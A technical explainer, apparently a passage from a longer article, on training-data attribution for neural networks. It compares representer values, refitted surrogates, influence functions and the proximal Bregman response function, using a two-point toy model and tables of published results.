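In the two-point example, the first point's contribution is twice the second's. But if we delete either point and retrain, keeping the factor of 1/2 in front of the remaining loss, Θ falls from 3/7 to 1/3, so the two leave-one-out effects are equal.

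This happens because deletion removes a point's curvature as well as its pull. The first point pulls twice as hard at the optimum, but the second contributes four times as much curvature. Without the second point, the objective is flatter, so the same pull moves the weight further. If we only slightly reduced how much each point counts in the objective, the curvature would hardly change, and the effects would be in the same 2 to 1 ratio as the contributions. In a model with many weights, the effects and contributions generally differ even for small reductions, because the curvature differs from one direction to another.

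The result also depends on how we define deletion. If we average the loss over the remaining points, as most training code would, deleting the first point lowers the output to 0.4. Deleting the second point raises the output to 0.5, even though that point's contribution is positive, because the first point then has twice as much weight relative to the penalty.

The two kinds of claim agree in one case, when an example exerts no pull at the optimum. Its representer value is then zero for every input. Deleting it and keeping the factor 1/n leaves the other pulls in balance, so the final layer would end up with the same weights. This holds only if the features stay the same, and in a real network the deleted example may have helped to shape them. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe attacks on training data that are visible only in a network's first layer, which a method that uses only the last layer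 would miss.

A reviewer of the original paper by Yeh and colleagues suggested ranking the training examples by the size of their representer values, removing the top 5 percent, then the top 10 percent and so on, and retraining each time until the model misclassified a chosen test image. This would directly test the effect of removing those examples. The published experiments do not include this test, although they do measure accuracy after correcting wrong labels.

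### Biases, early stopping and AdamW

Most final layers add a constant, called a bias, to each class's score. Yeh and colleagues leave the bias out of their theorem, and developers often leave it out of the penalty. When the bias is not penalised, the weights are still a weighted sum of training features, but the bias is an extra part of the score that cannot be attributed to any example. At a stationary point, the coefficients for each class then add up to zero, but this does not give a formula for the bias. The simplest fix is to penalise the bias like any other weight. Each class's bias then equals the sum of that class's coefficients, and α_i is added to each example's representer value.

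Developers who use early stopping halt training when the error on held-out data stops falling. This usually happens before the training objective reaches a minimum, so a residual gradient remains. Training for longer may not remove it, because large networks don't always approach a stationary point. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured the gradient over the full training set during training. With good optimisers, its length fell for CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. It hardly fell for GPT-2 and rose for the image collection ImageNet, even though the models kept improving. One possible reason, from *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022), is that some networks trained with weight decay have no useful stationary points near the path of training except where the curvature is too high for gradient descent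 to settle.

Both findings concern whole networks. Freezing the lower layers and training only the final one avoids the problem but changes the model. Sui, Wu and Sanner object in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion* (2021) that it's then unclear whether the explanation applies to the original network or the modified one.

The theorem also fails for AdamW, an optimiser widely used for language models, but for a different reason. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. With plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as the squared penalty. AdamW builds on Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. AdamW applies the decay after this division, so the decay no longer corresponds to a squared penalty in the objective.

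Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges when each step uses the full training set, it minimises the original loss, without a penalty, subject to no weight being larger in size than 1 divided by the decay factor. A decay factor of 0.01 would therefore allow weights of up to 100.

If no weight reaches that limit, the gradient of the unpenalised loss must be zero. The examples' gradients then cancel, so the representer sum is zero for every input, whatever the model's score. For weights at the limit, *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) describes a balance between the decay and the sign of the gradient. The sign gives only the direction of the examples' combined effect, so it offers no way to divide the weight among them. The paper adds that AdamW isn't known to converge in general.

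In practice, each step uses a small batch, so Adam's divisors partly reflect noise. A rough calculation suggests that each weight would then have its own effective penalty. Someone who had saved the divisors could still write the score as a sum, using a different measure of similarity, but the standard formula with a single λ would give the wrong answer.

### Exact sums from a record of training

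The stationary point matters because it gives the only equation that connects the finished weights to the training data when nothing else is available. A full record of training provides another equation, because the changes at each step add up to the total change, as in the idealised version of TracIn. This holds for any optimiser and any stopping point.

*Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (2021) uses this idea to break down a layer's weights, and therefore its scores, into the contributions of individual training steps. *ExPLAIND* (2025) also divides these contributions among the training examples, including for models trained with AdamW. The output does not change in a straight line as the parameters move from one step to the next, so *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) follows the parameters continuously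 along the path between steps and adds up the tiny changes in the output.

The same approach works for the two-point model that stopped at Θ = 0.3. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps, the first point's pulls contribute 0.141 in total, the second point's contribute 0.221, and the penalty subtracts 0.062. These add up to the output of 0.30, so this decomposition does not need a stationary point.

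But these contributions depend on how long training lasts. Once the model reaches the optimum, both points still push the weight up at every step, and the penalty pushes it back down by the same total amount. The credits for the two points therefore grow without limit, and the first point's credit eventually exceeds the second's, although the model has stopped changing.

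## If a model is refitted so that it can be explained, which model is explained?

Few people who want an explanation have a full record of the model's training, and most finished models are not at a stationary point of an objective with a weight penalty. Many methods therefore fit a second model that is at such a point and explain that model instead.

### Copying the original's outputs

Yeh and colleagues warn against simply adding a penalty and training the given model again. The retrained model may behave differently, and its representer values would then not explain the original. Instead, they train a new final layer to reproduce the original's outputs:

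imitation objective = average mismatch between the original's and the copy's outputs on the training examples + λ × sum of the squared final-layer weights

For a classifier, the mismatch is the usual classification loss with the original's probabilities in place of the label. Yeh and colleagues prove that without the penalty, a copy that minimises this loss gives the same probabilities as the original. The penalty moves the copy away from the original. They note that a small λ lets the copy be arbitrarily close but may slow training. A smaller λ also means that training has to reach the stationary point more precisely, because the representer sum divides any residual gradient by 2λ.

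Imitation also changes what the coefficients mean. For a given class, training example i now gets

α_i = (original's probability − copy's probability) / (2λn)

and the label no longer appears. Suppose there are 50,000 images, λ is 0.001, and a photograph has the label "zebra". If the original gives "antelope" a probability of 0.02 and the copy gives it 0.10, the photograph's coefficient for "antelope" is −0.0008. It would be the same if the label were "elephant". A wrong label matters only if the original learned it.

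Yeh and colleagues scored the images in the antelope case this way. The four mislabelled pictures presumably got negative values because the copy gave "antelope" more probability on them than the original did. This fits the idea that the original had learned to discount small antelopes, but the values directly measure where the copy fails to match the original.

The near-perfect correlation reported on CIFAR-10 is between the representer sum and the output of the refitted copy, so it does not measure how close the copy is to the original model.

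### Different penalties cite different images

Sui and colleagues used a network trained on CIFAR-10 to show two faults in this approach. They first explained one test image four times, changing only λ. The table gives the IDs of the top three training images.

| λ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4622 | 1612 | 4947 |
| 0.0001 | 1499 | 3291 | 3749 |
| 0.01 | 4275 | 3291 | 1499 |
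| 0.1 | 4275 | 3749 | 3112 |

The list for the weakest penalty shares no image with the other three. The order changes because each λ produces a different copy, not because of the division by 2λn, which scales every value equally. When λ is very large, the copy's weights are close to zero and it gives all classes nearly the same probability. Every training image that the original confidently assigns to a class then has almost the same coefficient for that class, so the ranking of those images depends on feature similarity alone. When λ is small, the largest coefficients go to the images on which the original's predictions are hardest to imitate. Some of the difference between the lists may also come from incomplete training, which would distort the list most at the smallest λ.

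Sui and colleagues then kept λ fixed and explained four test images that the network had put in the same class. The explanation for each cited training images 1499, 3291 and 3749, in that order. The coefficients are the same for every test image, and the similarities hardly vary within a class because the final-layer features of its images tend to lie close together. A training image with ten times the coefficient of another ranks higher unless the test image is more than ten times as similar to the other one.

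Sui and colleagues object that this explains the class and not the individual prediction. The list may be accurate about the copy, because the copy's scores are sums with the same large terms. But it gives little help to someone who wants to know why the network got one image wrong and a similar one right.

### Rebuilding the original from a nearby point

Sui and colleagues propose a method that needs neither a copy nor λ, which they call local Jacobian expansion. It works as follows:

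1. Assume that the average gradient of the loss is close to zero at the original final-layer weights, Θ.
2. Take one small step uphill, so that the loss rises slightly, to nearby weights Θ*.
3. Use the gradients and the Hessian H at Θ* to estimate where the gradient returns to zero. This gives Θ ≈ Θ* − (1/n) Σ H⁻¹∇L_i, where ∇L_i is the gradient of the loss on training example i at Θ*.
4. Multiply by the features f of the new input, and divide the Θ* term equally among the n training examples.

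Each training example then contributes

(Θ*·f)/n − (H⁻¹∇L_i)·f/n

to the score. Sui and colleagues go on to rewrite this as a coefficient times a similarity. That step divides by a feature vector, which is not a valid operation in general, but the sum above doesn't depend on it. Because the contributions add up to approximately the original's score, they describe the explanation as faithful to the original model.

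This is true as an additive claim, but it gives almost no information about which training examples mattered. Suppose the original model's score is 8 and the score at Θ* is 7.9. The method divides 7.9 of the 8 points equally among all training examples. The terms that differ between examples add up to only 0.1, which is the shift the method itself introduced in step 2.

Those differing terms determine the ranking. As the uphill step shrinks, they approach the influence function for the class score, computed for the final layer only. The published results fit this. For three randomly selected test images, Sui and colleagues show the four most positive and four most negative training images according to each method, and 22 of the 24 are the same. For another test image, the top three training images stayed the same when they varied the learning rate for the uphill step from 0.0005 to 0.01.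 So the rankings describe the original model about as well as final-layer influence functions do, and under the same conditions.

The main condition is step 1, which refitting was supposed to ensure. Sui and colleagues think this condition often holds in practice because developers usually train classifiers to near convergence, though they name early stopping as an exception. Weight decay is another exception, because it balances the gradient of the loss before that gradient reaches zero.

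Even a tiny gradient can be too large if the curvature is equally tiny. For example, a model might have one weight, Θ, and one training example whose loss, log(1 + e^(−Θ)), keeps falling as Θ grows. At Θ = 10 the gradient is −0.000045, which looks like convergence. But if we step back to 9.9 and apply step 3, we get 10.9. For an input with feature 1, the sum is then 10.9, while the model's score is 10. The part specific to the training example is 1.0, ten times what it should be. Sui and colleagues suggest damping when the loss isn't convex. Here, damping of 0.01 would shrink that part to 0.005, so the answer would depend on the damping constant much as the earlier lists depended on λ.

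Sui and colleagues also argue for their method on the grounds that its lists look coherent. The list for a positive film review that begins "This movie" included three positive reviews that also begin with "This", which they take as a hint about what the model had generalised. The match makes the list plausible, but testing whether the model uses the opening word would require changing that word and seeing if the prediction changes.

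### Surrogates built from the whole network's gradients

A refitted final layer can't represent what a training example did to the layers below. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds a surrogate from the neural tangent kernel, which covers every layer. A kernel measures similarity as a dot product of features. In this one, the features are gradients, so two inputs are similar if the same small change to the network's parameters would change its outputs for both in the same way. Engel and colleagues prefer a version that sums these dot products over the classes and rescales the total so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself.

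The surrogate's score for a class is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to all training examples, plus a bias. Engel and colleagues learn the weights from the true labels rather than from the network's outputs. They divide the bias equally among the training examples so that the examples' contributions add up to the score.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau between the two models' probabilities for the correct class. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, tau ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, and the surrogate's test accuracy was within 2.2 percentage points of the network's. They avoided the ordinary correlation that Yeh and colleagues used because, in a two-class task, it is close to 1 for any two accurate models, even independent ones, since both models' outputs cluster near 0 and 1 on the same inputs. Even tau would be about 0.5 for two such models. If the classes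 are equally common, half of all pairs of inputs contain one from each class, and both models put nearly all of those pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.7 in a two-class task may therefore show less agreement than it seems to.

Engel and colleagues also report shared errors. They take the test inputs that at least one of the two models gets wrong and measure the share that both assign to the same wrong class. The table compares their preferred kernel with one based on final-layer features, for an image network and for a language model that judges whether sentences are grammatical.

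| Network and kernel | Tau, fitted to labels | Tau, fitted to the network's outputs | Shared errors, fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, gradients | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, final-layer features | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| BERT on grammar, gradients | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| BERT on grammar, final-layer features | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Surrogates that learned from the labels mostly agreed better with the network than those that learned from the network itself. Engel and colleagues speculate that this is because the surrogate and the network are then solving the same problem. For BERT, the gradient-kernel surrogate orders the probabilities much more like the network does, but the surrogate using final-layer features reproduces the network's mistakes far better, so which one is closer to the original depends on which behaviour the explanation is about.

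### A surrogate that cites few examples

Engel and colleagues never saw a small number of training examples dominate an attribution when they used their preferred kernel. They conclude that showing the top few examples without the rest of the distribution can mislead. In *DualXDA*, Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024) instead want short lists, because people find them easier to interpret, so they choose a surrogate that produces them.

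They replace the final layer with a support vector machine, a classifier trained to score the correct class at least 1 higher than every other class. Training examples where the gap is larger than 1 get a coefficient of exactly zero, so only the rest, called support vectors, contribute to the explanation. As with representer values, each contribution is a coefficient times a feature similarity. The contributions add up exactly to the surrogate's score, but only approximately to the original model's.

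A constant, C, sets how heavily margin violations count in the surrogate's training. On a collection of animal photographs, a C of 0.1 put all of the attribution on 0.1 percent of the training images. A larger C amounts to a weaker penalty on the weights, so choosing C raises the same difficulty as choosing λ. Yolcu and colleagues report how DualXDA ranks with the best C for each test. More support vectors helped to find misleading shortcuts in the data, and fewer helped to select a small representative training set. Choosing C by task therefore changes the length of the list of cited examples, while the original model stays the same.

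Yolcu and colleagues compared both their surrogate, DualXDA, and the copy that Yeh and colleagues use with the original model. They compared the direction of the final-layer weights, the direction of the vector of class scores, and the predicted classes. Agreement was high for both surrogates, and for DualXDA it was mostly highest at a C of 0.001. But comparing directions ignores size. Doubling every score would make the model more confident without changing the direction. Both surrogates also keep the original's lower layers, which makes agreement easier and means the comparisons don't test the role of training examples in those layers.

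They then shortened the representer explanations by keeping only the largest coefficients, as many as DualXDA had support vectors. Agreement with the original dropped sharply on two of the three datasets. The top of a representer list therefore often accounts for only a small part of the copy's scores, which supports the warning from Engel and colleagues.

Yolcu and colleagues also prove that, for every training example not exactly on the margin, their score equals an influence, which is the rate at which a class score changes as the example loses weight. But the theorem is about the surrogate, a support vector machine, so its counterfactual claim is correct for that model and not guaranteed for the original.

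### Scoring examples without refitting

Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, avoid surrogates. For each example, their method, HD-Explain, uses the trained network to compute the log-probabilities of all classes and how the log-probability of the example's label changes with each input value. To compare two examples, it combines these results with an ordinary measure of similarity between them. Since a new input has no label, the method uses the predicted class. For CIFAR-10 it stores 3,082 numbers per training image, one for each of the 3,072 input values and 10 classes, whereas gradients for the whole network would take millions.

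Sarvmaili and colleagues base their score on a discrepancy between a dataset and the distribution that a model encodes. They argue that good training makes this discrepancy small. The discrepancy is an average over pairs of examples, and the score is the term for a single pair. To derive it, they treat labels as continuous numbers and assume that all inputs in the dataset are equally likely, a simplification that they admit "appears hasty" but defend for this purpose.

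The scores describe the original network in that every quantity comes from it, but they don't add up to its output or estimate the effect of removing an example. The argument about training also applies only to the average, not to any one pair. If two networks computed the same function after training on different data, HD-Explain would give a photograph the same score for both, even if only one of them had trained on it. HD-Explain is best understood as a similarity search that uses the network's sensitivity to its input.

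### The axiom that fails outside the kernel's span

Tsai and colleagues, in their work on generalized representers, fit many of these methods into one scheme. They start from six axioms, where an example's effect means the score that the explanation gives it:

- Efficiency: the effects of all training examples on an input add up to the model's output.
- Self-explanation: an example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other.
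- Symmetric zero: if two examples each affect their own predictions and the first has no effect on the second, the second has no effect on the first.
- Symmetric cycle: the product of the effects around any loop of training examples is the same in both directions.
- Continuity: a tiny change to the new input changes the effects only slightly.
- Irreducibility: for any set of training examples, the table of their effects on one another has a determinant of at least zero.

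The last five properties force each effect to be a coefficient times a similarity. Continuity and irreducibility are mainly technical and ensure that the similarity measure is a valid kernel.

Efficiency, the requirement that the training examples' effects add up to the model's output, is the axiom that can fail. Weighted sums of similarities to the training examples can produce only certain functions, which make up the kernel's span. If the original model is outside the span, no choice of weights satisfies efficiency for every input. Tsai and colleagues then fit the closest function in the span, using an imitation objective with a penalty, and the difference between that function and the original model remains unexplained. Yeh and colleagues' method is the special case in which the kernel compares final-layer features.

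In that special case, the original is normally already in the span, because there are far more training images than features. The sum can therefore be made correct without refitting, using a rule to choose one of the many sets of coefficients that work. Refitting provides such a rule, but it also changes the model.

Coefficients from the fitted surrogate did not pick out the examples with the largest effect on retraining. Tsai and colleagues removed up to 10 percent of the training data, starting with the examples that a method scored as most negative, and retrained. For two classes of CIFAR-10, the model's score rose by an average of 2.27 with coefficients from the surrogate, 2.81 with coefficients from the original model's loss gradients, and 3.26 with coefficients accumulated during training. The last two methods, however, do not guarantee that the effects add up to the output. Tsai and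 colleagues suggest that gradients become less informative once the loss has flattened.

### Same outputs, different training examples

Two models can agree on ordinary test data and still have learned different things. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled them as one target class. The trained network then gave the target label to test images with a yellow square. A surrogate based on final-layer features was only 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the network on unmarked test images, but it was 81 points worse at giving marked ones the target label. This surrogate mostly lacked the rule the network had learned from the altered training images, so an explanation based on it would have been badly wrong about the role of those images. The researchers' preferred gradient kernel stayed within half a point of the network on both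 sets of test images.

A network and the model built to explain it can also respond differently to deliberate attacks. Engel and colleagues trained networks to separate handwritten 1s from 7s, then built support vector machines from the networks' gradients. Small pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes fooled the support vector machines far more easily than the networks.

Testing on a wider range of inputs would catch failures like these, but even two models that agree on every possible input may rely on different training examples. Tsai and colleagues point out that the surrogate need not be fitted on the data that trained the original. For example, someone could fit a surrogate on 50,000 photographs that the original network never saw. If those photographs were similar enough to the original training set, the surrogate could match the network just as closely, but its explanations would cite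 only photographs that had no part in training the network.

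## What do influence functions measure when training has not converged?

Influence functions use the original model's final parameters, so they don't require a surrogate or a record of training. But their usual derivation, like the representer theorem, assumes that training ended at a stationary point.

### Deriving the formula

Write J for the training objective over n examples, including any weight penalty, L_i for the loss on example i, and H for the Hessian of J. The derivation goes as follows:

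1. Start at the parameters that minimise J, where the gradient ∇J is zero.
2. Give example i a small extra weight ε, so that the objective becomes J + εL_i. The minimum moves to a new place, where ∇J + ε∇L_i = 0.
3. Work out how far it moved. Shifting the parameters by a small amount Δ changes ∇J by about HΔ, and this has to cancel the new pull ε∇L_i. So Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L_i.
4. Deleting the example takes away its 1/n share of the objective, so set ε to −1/n. The estimated shift is H⁻¹∇L_i/n.
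5. Multiply this shift by the gradient of an output to estimate how that output would change.

Each of the four assumptions comes in at a particular step:

- A unique optimum (step 2). If J has several minima, the formula follows the one nearest the finished model, while retraining from scratch may end at another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the derivation itself also works at a local optimum. The assumption matters when someone reads the result as a forecast of retraining.
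- A zero gradient (steps 1 and 3). If the gradient is not zero at the start, more training would move the parameters even with no change to the data.
- An invertible Hessian (step 3). If the objective is flat in some direction, H has no inverse, because nothing limits how far a pull in that direction would move the parameters.
- A small change (steps 3 and 4). The formula takes the rate of change at ε = 0 and assumes that it holds all the way to −1/n.

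The earlier model with one weight and two training points shows the error that the last assumption introduces. At its optimum, Θ = 3/7, the Hessian is 3.5 and the gradients of the two losses are −4/7 and −2/7. The formula therefore predicts that deleting the first point changes the output by −0.082 and deleting the second changes it by −0.041, but retraining gives −0.095 for both.

The first three assumptions hold exactly here, so the whole gap comes from treating deletion as a small change. The Hessian is 3.0 without the first point and 1.5 without the second, and dividing by those numbers instead of 3.5 gives −0.095 both times. The estimate is 14 percent too small for the first point and 57 percent too small for the second. With 50,000 training examples, one example usually contributes a negligible part of the curvature, and this error almost vanishes. The error can still be large for an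 example that is almost the only one constraining some direction, such as the only photograph of a rare species.

Suppose training stops at Θ = 0.3. The formula gives −0.100 for the first point and −0.114 for the second, so their order has reversed. Deleting the first point and then continuing training to the new optimum raises the output by 0.033, although the formula predicted a fall. The rise comes from the extra training, which would have raised the output by 0.129 with both points still in the data.

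### The charge of fragility

Koh and Liang reported good agreement with retraining for a small image network of 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this held more widely. They first used a dataset of flower measurements and a tiny network whose exact Hessian they could compute. When they trained with a weight penalty, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the effects of retraining. Without the penalty, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

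For larger networks, they chose the test image with the highest loss and retrained without each of the 40 training images that had the highest estimated influence on it. The table shows the rank correlations for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks get deeper from top to bottom.

| Network | MNIST, with penalty | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with penalty | CIFAR-10, without |
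|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Agreement mostly gets worse as networks get deeper. The weight penalty improved agreement for every network on MNIST, but two of the four networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Agreement also depended on the images. For the small network, Basu and colleagues found correlations from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and lower correlations for training images with low estimated influence.

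To save computation, however, they continued training from the trained parameters for about 6 percent of the original number of steps instead of retraining from scratch. They report that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations, but continuing from a model that has not converged mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of training longer, as in the two-point model.

This problem is plain in Basu and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. The correlations were below 0.15. They then trained the same model for two more passes through the data without deleting anything, and the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Deleting a single training image probably changes the loss much less than that, so the low correlations tell us little about influence functions. Basu and colleagues call these reference values noisy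 and suggest deleting groups of images instead.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, conclude that leave-one-out retraining is not a gold standard for deep networks. They trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images, and computed every image's leave-one-out effect on 200 test images. When they repeated this from different random starting values, the two sets of leave-one-out effects had an average rank correlation of only 0.04. The same figure for influence functions was 0.01.

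That conclusion is right if we want to know which examples matter to the training procedure in general. But an influence function describes one model, and in principle it could match the leave-one-out effects for that model's starting values even if those effects would differ in another run. Instability between runs therefore doesn't fully excuse a poor match within one run.

### Five sources of disagreement

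Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out to find where the mismatch comes from. They built a chain of models that leads from retraining to the influence estimate and changes one thing at each step. The distance between neighbouring models in the chain is the size of that step. The five steps are:

- Warm-start gap: the difference between retraining from the original random values and retraining from the finished parameters. A network with more parameters than training examples has many equally good minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches.
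- Proximity gap: the effect of damping. Damping has the same effect as penalising the squared distance from the finished parameters, so a damped estimate describes a model that pays a price for moving.
- Non-convergence gap: the effect of training longer, which retraining includes and the influence estimate leaves out.
- Linearisation error: the difference between the model's actual response to the deletion, with the first three changes in place, and a first-order estimate of that response.
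- Solver error: the inaccuracy from computing H⁻¹∇L_i approximately, because large networks make the exact calculation too expensive.

Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because they see them as differences between questions, and the last two as mistakes in answering a single question. For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured the average distance between neighbouring models' outputs on the training data.

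| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
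| Small language model, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Logistic regression, a single-layer classifier, meets all the assumptions when it is trained to convergence with a weight penalty, and none of these problems arise. For the networks, the three gaps are far larger than the two errors. In the language model, the gaps total about 150 and the errors about 8.

The small errors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because the table gives absolute distances without comparing them with the size of the effect that the formula is meant to estimate. Damping and the other changes hold the network close to its finished state, so deleting one example may hardly move it, and any estimate near zero would then have a tiny error. Bae and colleagues also ran the retraining from scratch for 50 percent longer than the original training, so it does not quite measure the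 usual leave-one-out effect.

In tests of one network on MNIST, they also found that longer training reduced the non-convergence gap and that a stronger weight penalty reduced the overall discrepancy. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still call the proposed reason for the fragility unclear, and they re-examine the metrics and procedures used to validate the method.

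### The proximal Bregman response function

If the three gaps are differences between questions, we need to know which question is left. Bae and colleagues define it through what they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For training example i, it gives the parameters that minimise

average mismatch with the finished model's outputs − (loss on example i)/n + (γ/2) × squared distance from the finished parameters

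where γ is the damping constant and the average runs over the training data. The mismatch is a Bregman divergence, which is the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line forecast from the old output. For the usual classification loss, minimising it amounts to training on the finished model's own predictions in place of the labels, like the imitation objective that Yeh and colleagues use to fit their copy.

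The first and third terms can't go below zero and are zero at the finished parameters, so those parameters minimize both terms, however early training stopped. The middle term has a minus sign, so it favors parameters that do slightly worse on example i. The PBRF therefore describes what would happen if the finished model partly unlearned one example while its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their original values.

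Repeating the earlier derivation with this objective gives an estimated shift of

(G + γI)⁻¹∇L_i/n

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network's outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the parameters. G has no negative curvature for common losses, so G + γI always has an inverse. Researchers already used this formula as a practical fix for the Hessian. The PBRF gives it a meaning that doesn't depend on convergence.

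Bae and colleagues then compared influence estimates with three references, using the change in test loss after deleting random MNIST images. These are the rank correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
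| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With so few deletions per network, the individual values are uncertain, but the estimates clearly follow the PBRF and barely predict the results of retraining from scratch. How well they follow the PBRF varies by network. For LeNet, the ordinary correlation with the PBRF was 0.93 but the rank correlation was 0.52, probably because the estimates got a few large effects right and put many of the small ones in the wrong order.

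Agreement with retraining is also worse here than for many of the networks that Basu and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that Basu and colleagues deleted the images with the highest estimated influence, while Bae and colleagues deleted images at random. Deleting a random image usually has little effect, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

### Who needs to know the PBRF?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one they are usually taken to estimate, so they are not necessarily fragile. That accuracy helps only people who want to know the quantity they do estimate.

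Influence functions are fairly well suited to finding wrong labels. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10 percent of a set of MNIST images and ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20 percent of the ranking by the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) found more than 80 percent of the mislabelled images, and influence functions also did much better than checking at random. Mislabelled images stand out because they are harder for the model to fit, and detecting this doesn't require predicting the effect of retraining. But random checking is a weak baseline, and ranking the images by their loss would have been a tougher comparison.

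A developer who plans to delete some images and train again has a different question, and the near-zero correlations in the first column of the table mean that influence estimates are a poor guide to the answer. The two-point model shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. When training stops at Θ = 0.3, and we treat the weight penalty in the same way as the losses, the PBRF lowers the output by 0.117 for the first point and by 0.267 for the second, more than twice as much. If the developer instead deletes one point and trains to convergence, the result is the same whichever point they delete.

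Some of the three gaps are also easier to excuse than others. Bae and colleagues argue that the effect of longer training is a nuisance, and that leaving it out arguably makes influence functions more useful than retraining. This is convincing, because someone who asks about one photograph doesn't want an answer that mostly reflects two more passes through the data. The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss, because a developer who retrains from scratch will get a model trained from a different starting point.

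The proximity gap also depends on the damping constant. Analysts usually choose this constant to make the calculation stable, but in the PBRF it also sets how much the model may move. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduced the solver and linearisation errors but increased the proximity gap. An analyst can therefore estimate the PBRF more accurately by increasing the damping, but the PBRF then describes a model that is less free to respond. Any explanation that relies on the PBRF should at least report the damping, since two analysts who use different values are asking different questions.

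### Further training as a reference

Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF uses a non-standard objective tailored to be close to influence functions. Their own reference, for an analyst who has only the finished model, continues training with the ordinary objective. The score is

output after further training without example i − output after further training on all the data

averaged over many random orders of the data. The subtraction removes the effect of training longer, which had spoiled the ImageNet comparison.

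Bae and colleagues had tried a similar subtraction without the averaging. On four small networks, influence estimates had rank correlations between −0.14 and 0.57 with plain retraining from the finished model. After the subtraction, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.75. This improvement is better evidence for their account of non-convergence than the match with the PBRF, because it was measured with the ordinary training objective.

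Further training also shows what the standard formula leaves out. Suppose the finished model is not at a stationary point, and let Δ_all be the shift that further training on all the data would cause. Wei and colleagues show that the estimated difference between the two further-trained models is then

(H + γI)⁻¹(∇L_i + H_iΔ_all)/n

where H_i is the Hessian of the loss on example i alone, and H and γ are on the scale of the average loss. The second term in the brackets is the new one. It adjusts the gradient of example i for the distance that the model still has to travel, so that the formula uses roughly the gradient the example will have when the model gets there. At a stationary point Δ_all is zero and the usual formula returns. Earlier work dropped the term on the grounds that it is negligible close to a stationary point.

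In the two-point model at Θ = 0.3, Δ_all is 0.129 without damping. Adding the new term changes the gradients from −0.7 and −0.8 to −0.571 and −0.286, which are exactly their values at the optimum. The estimates return to −0.082 and −0.041, and the first point ranks first again. The correction is exact here because the objective is quadratic. The error from treating deletion as a small change remains, since further training to convergence gives −0.095 for both points. Wei and colleagues left the term out of their main experiments to stay consistent with existing methods, so those results don't show how much it helps in a real network.

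Those experiments covered four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a collection of film reviews. For each dataset, Wei and colleagues continued training with one example left out at a time, for 50 or 100 examples, using 100 random orders of the data. They used cosine similarity to compare the results with the scores from eight methods. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

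First-order methods use gradients but ignore curvature. The simplest takes the dot product of the training example's and test example's gradients at the final parameters. Its scores were initially among the closest to the effects of further training, but the match worsened as training continued. For the main influence-function methods, the match held steady or improved with more training, but it was never as close as the first-order methods' best.

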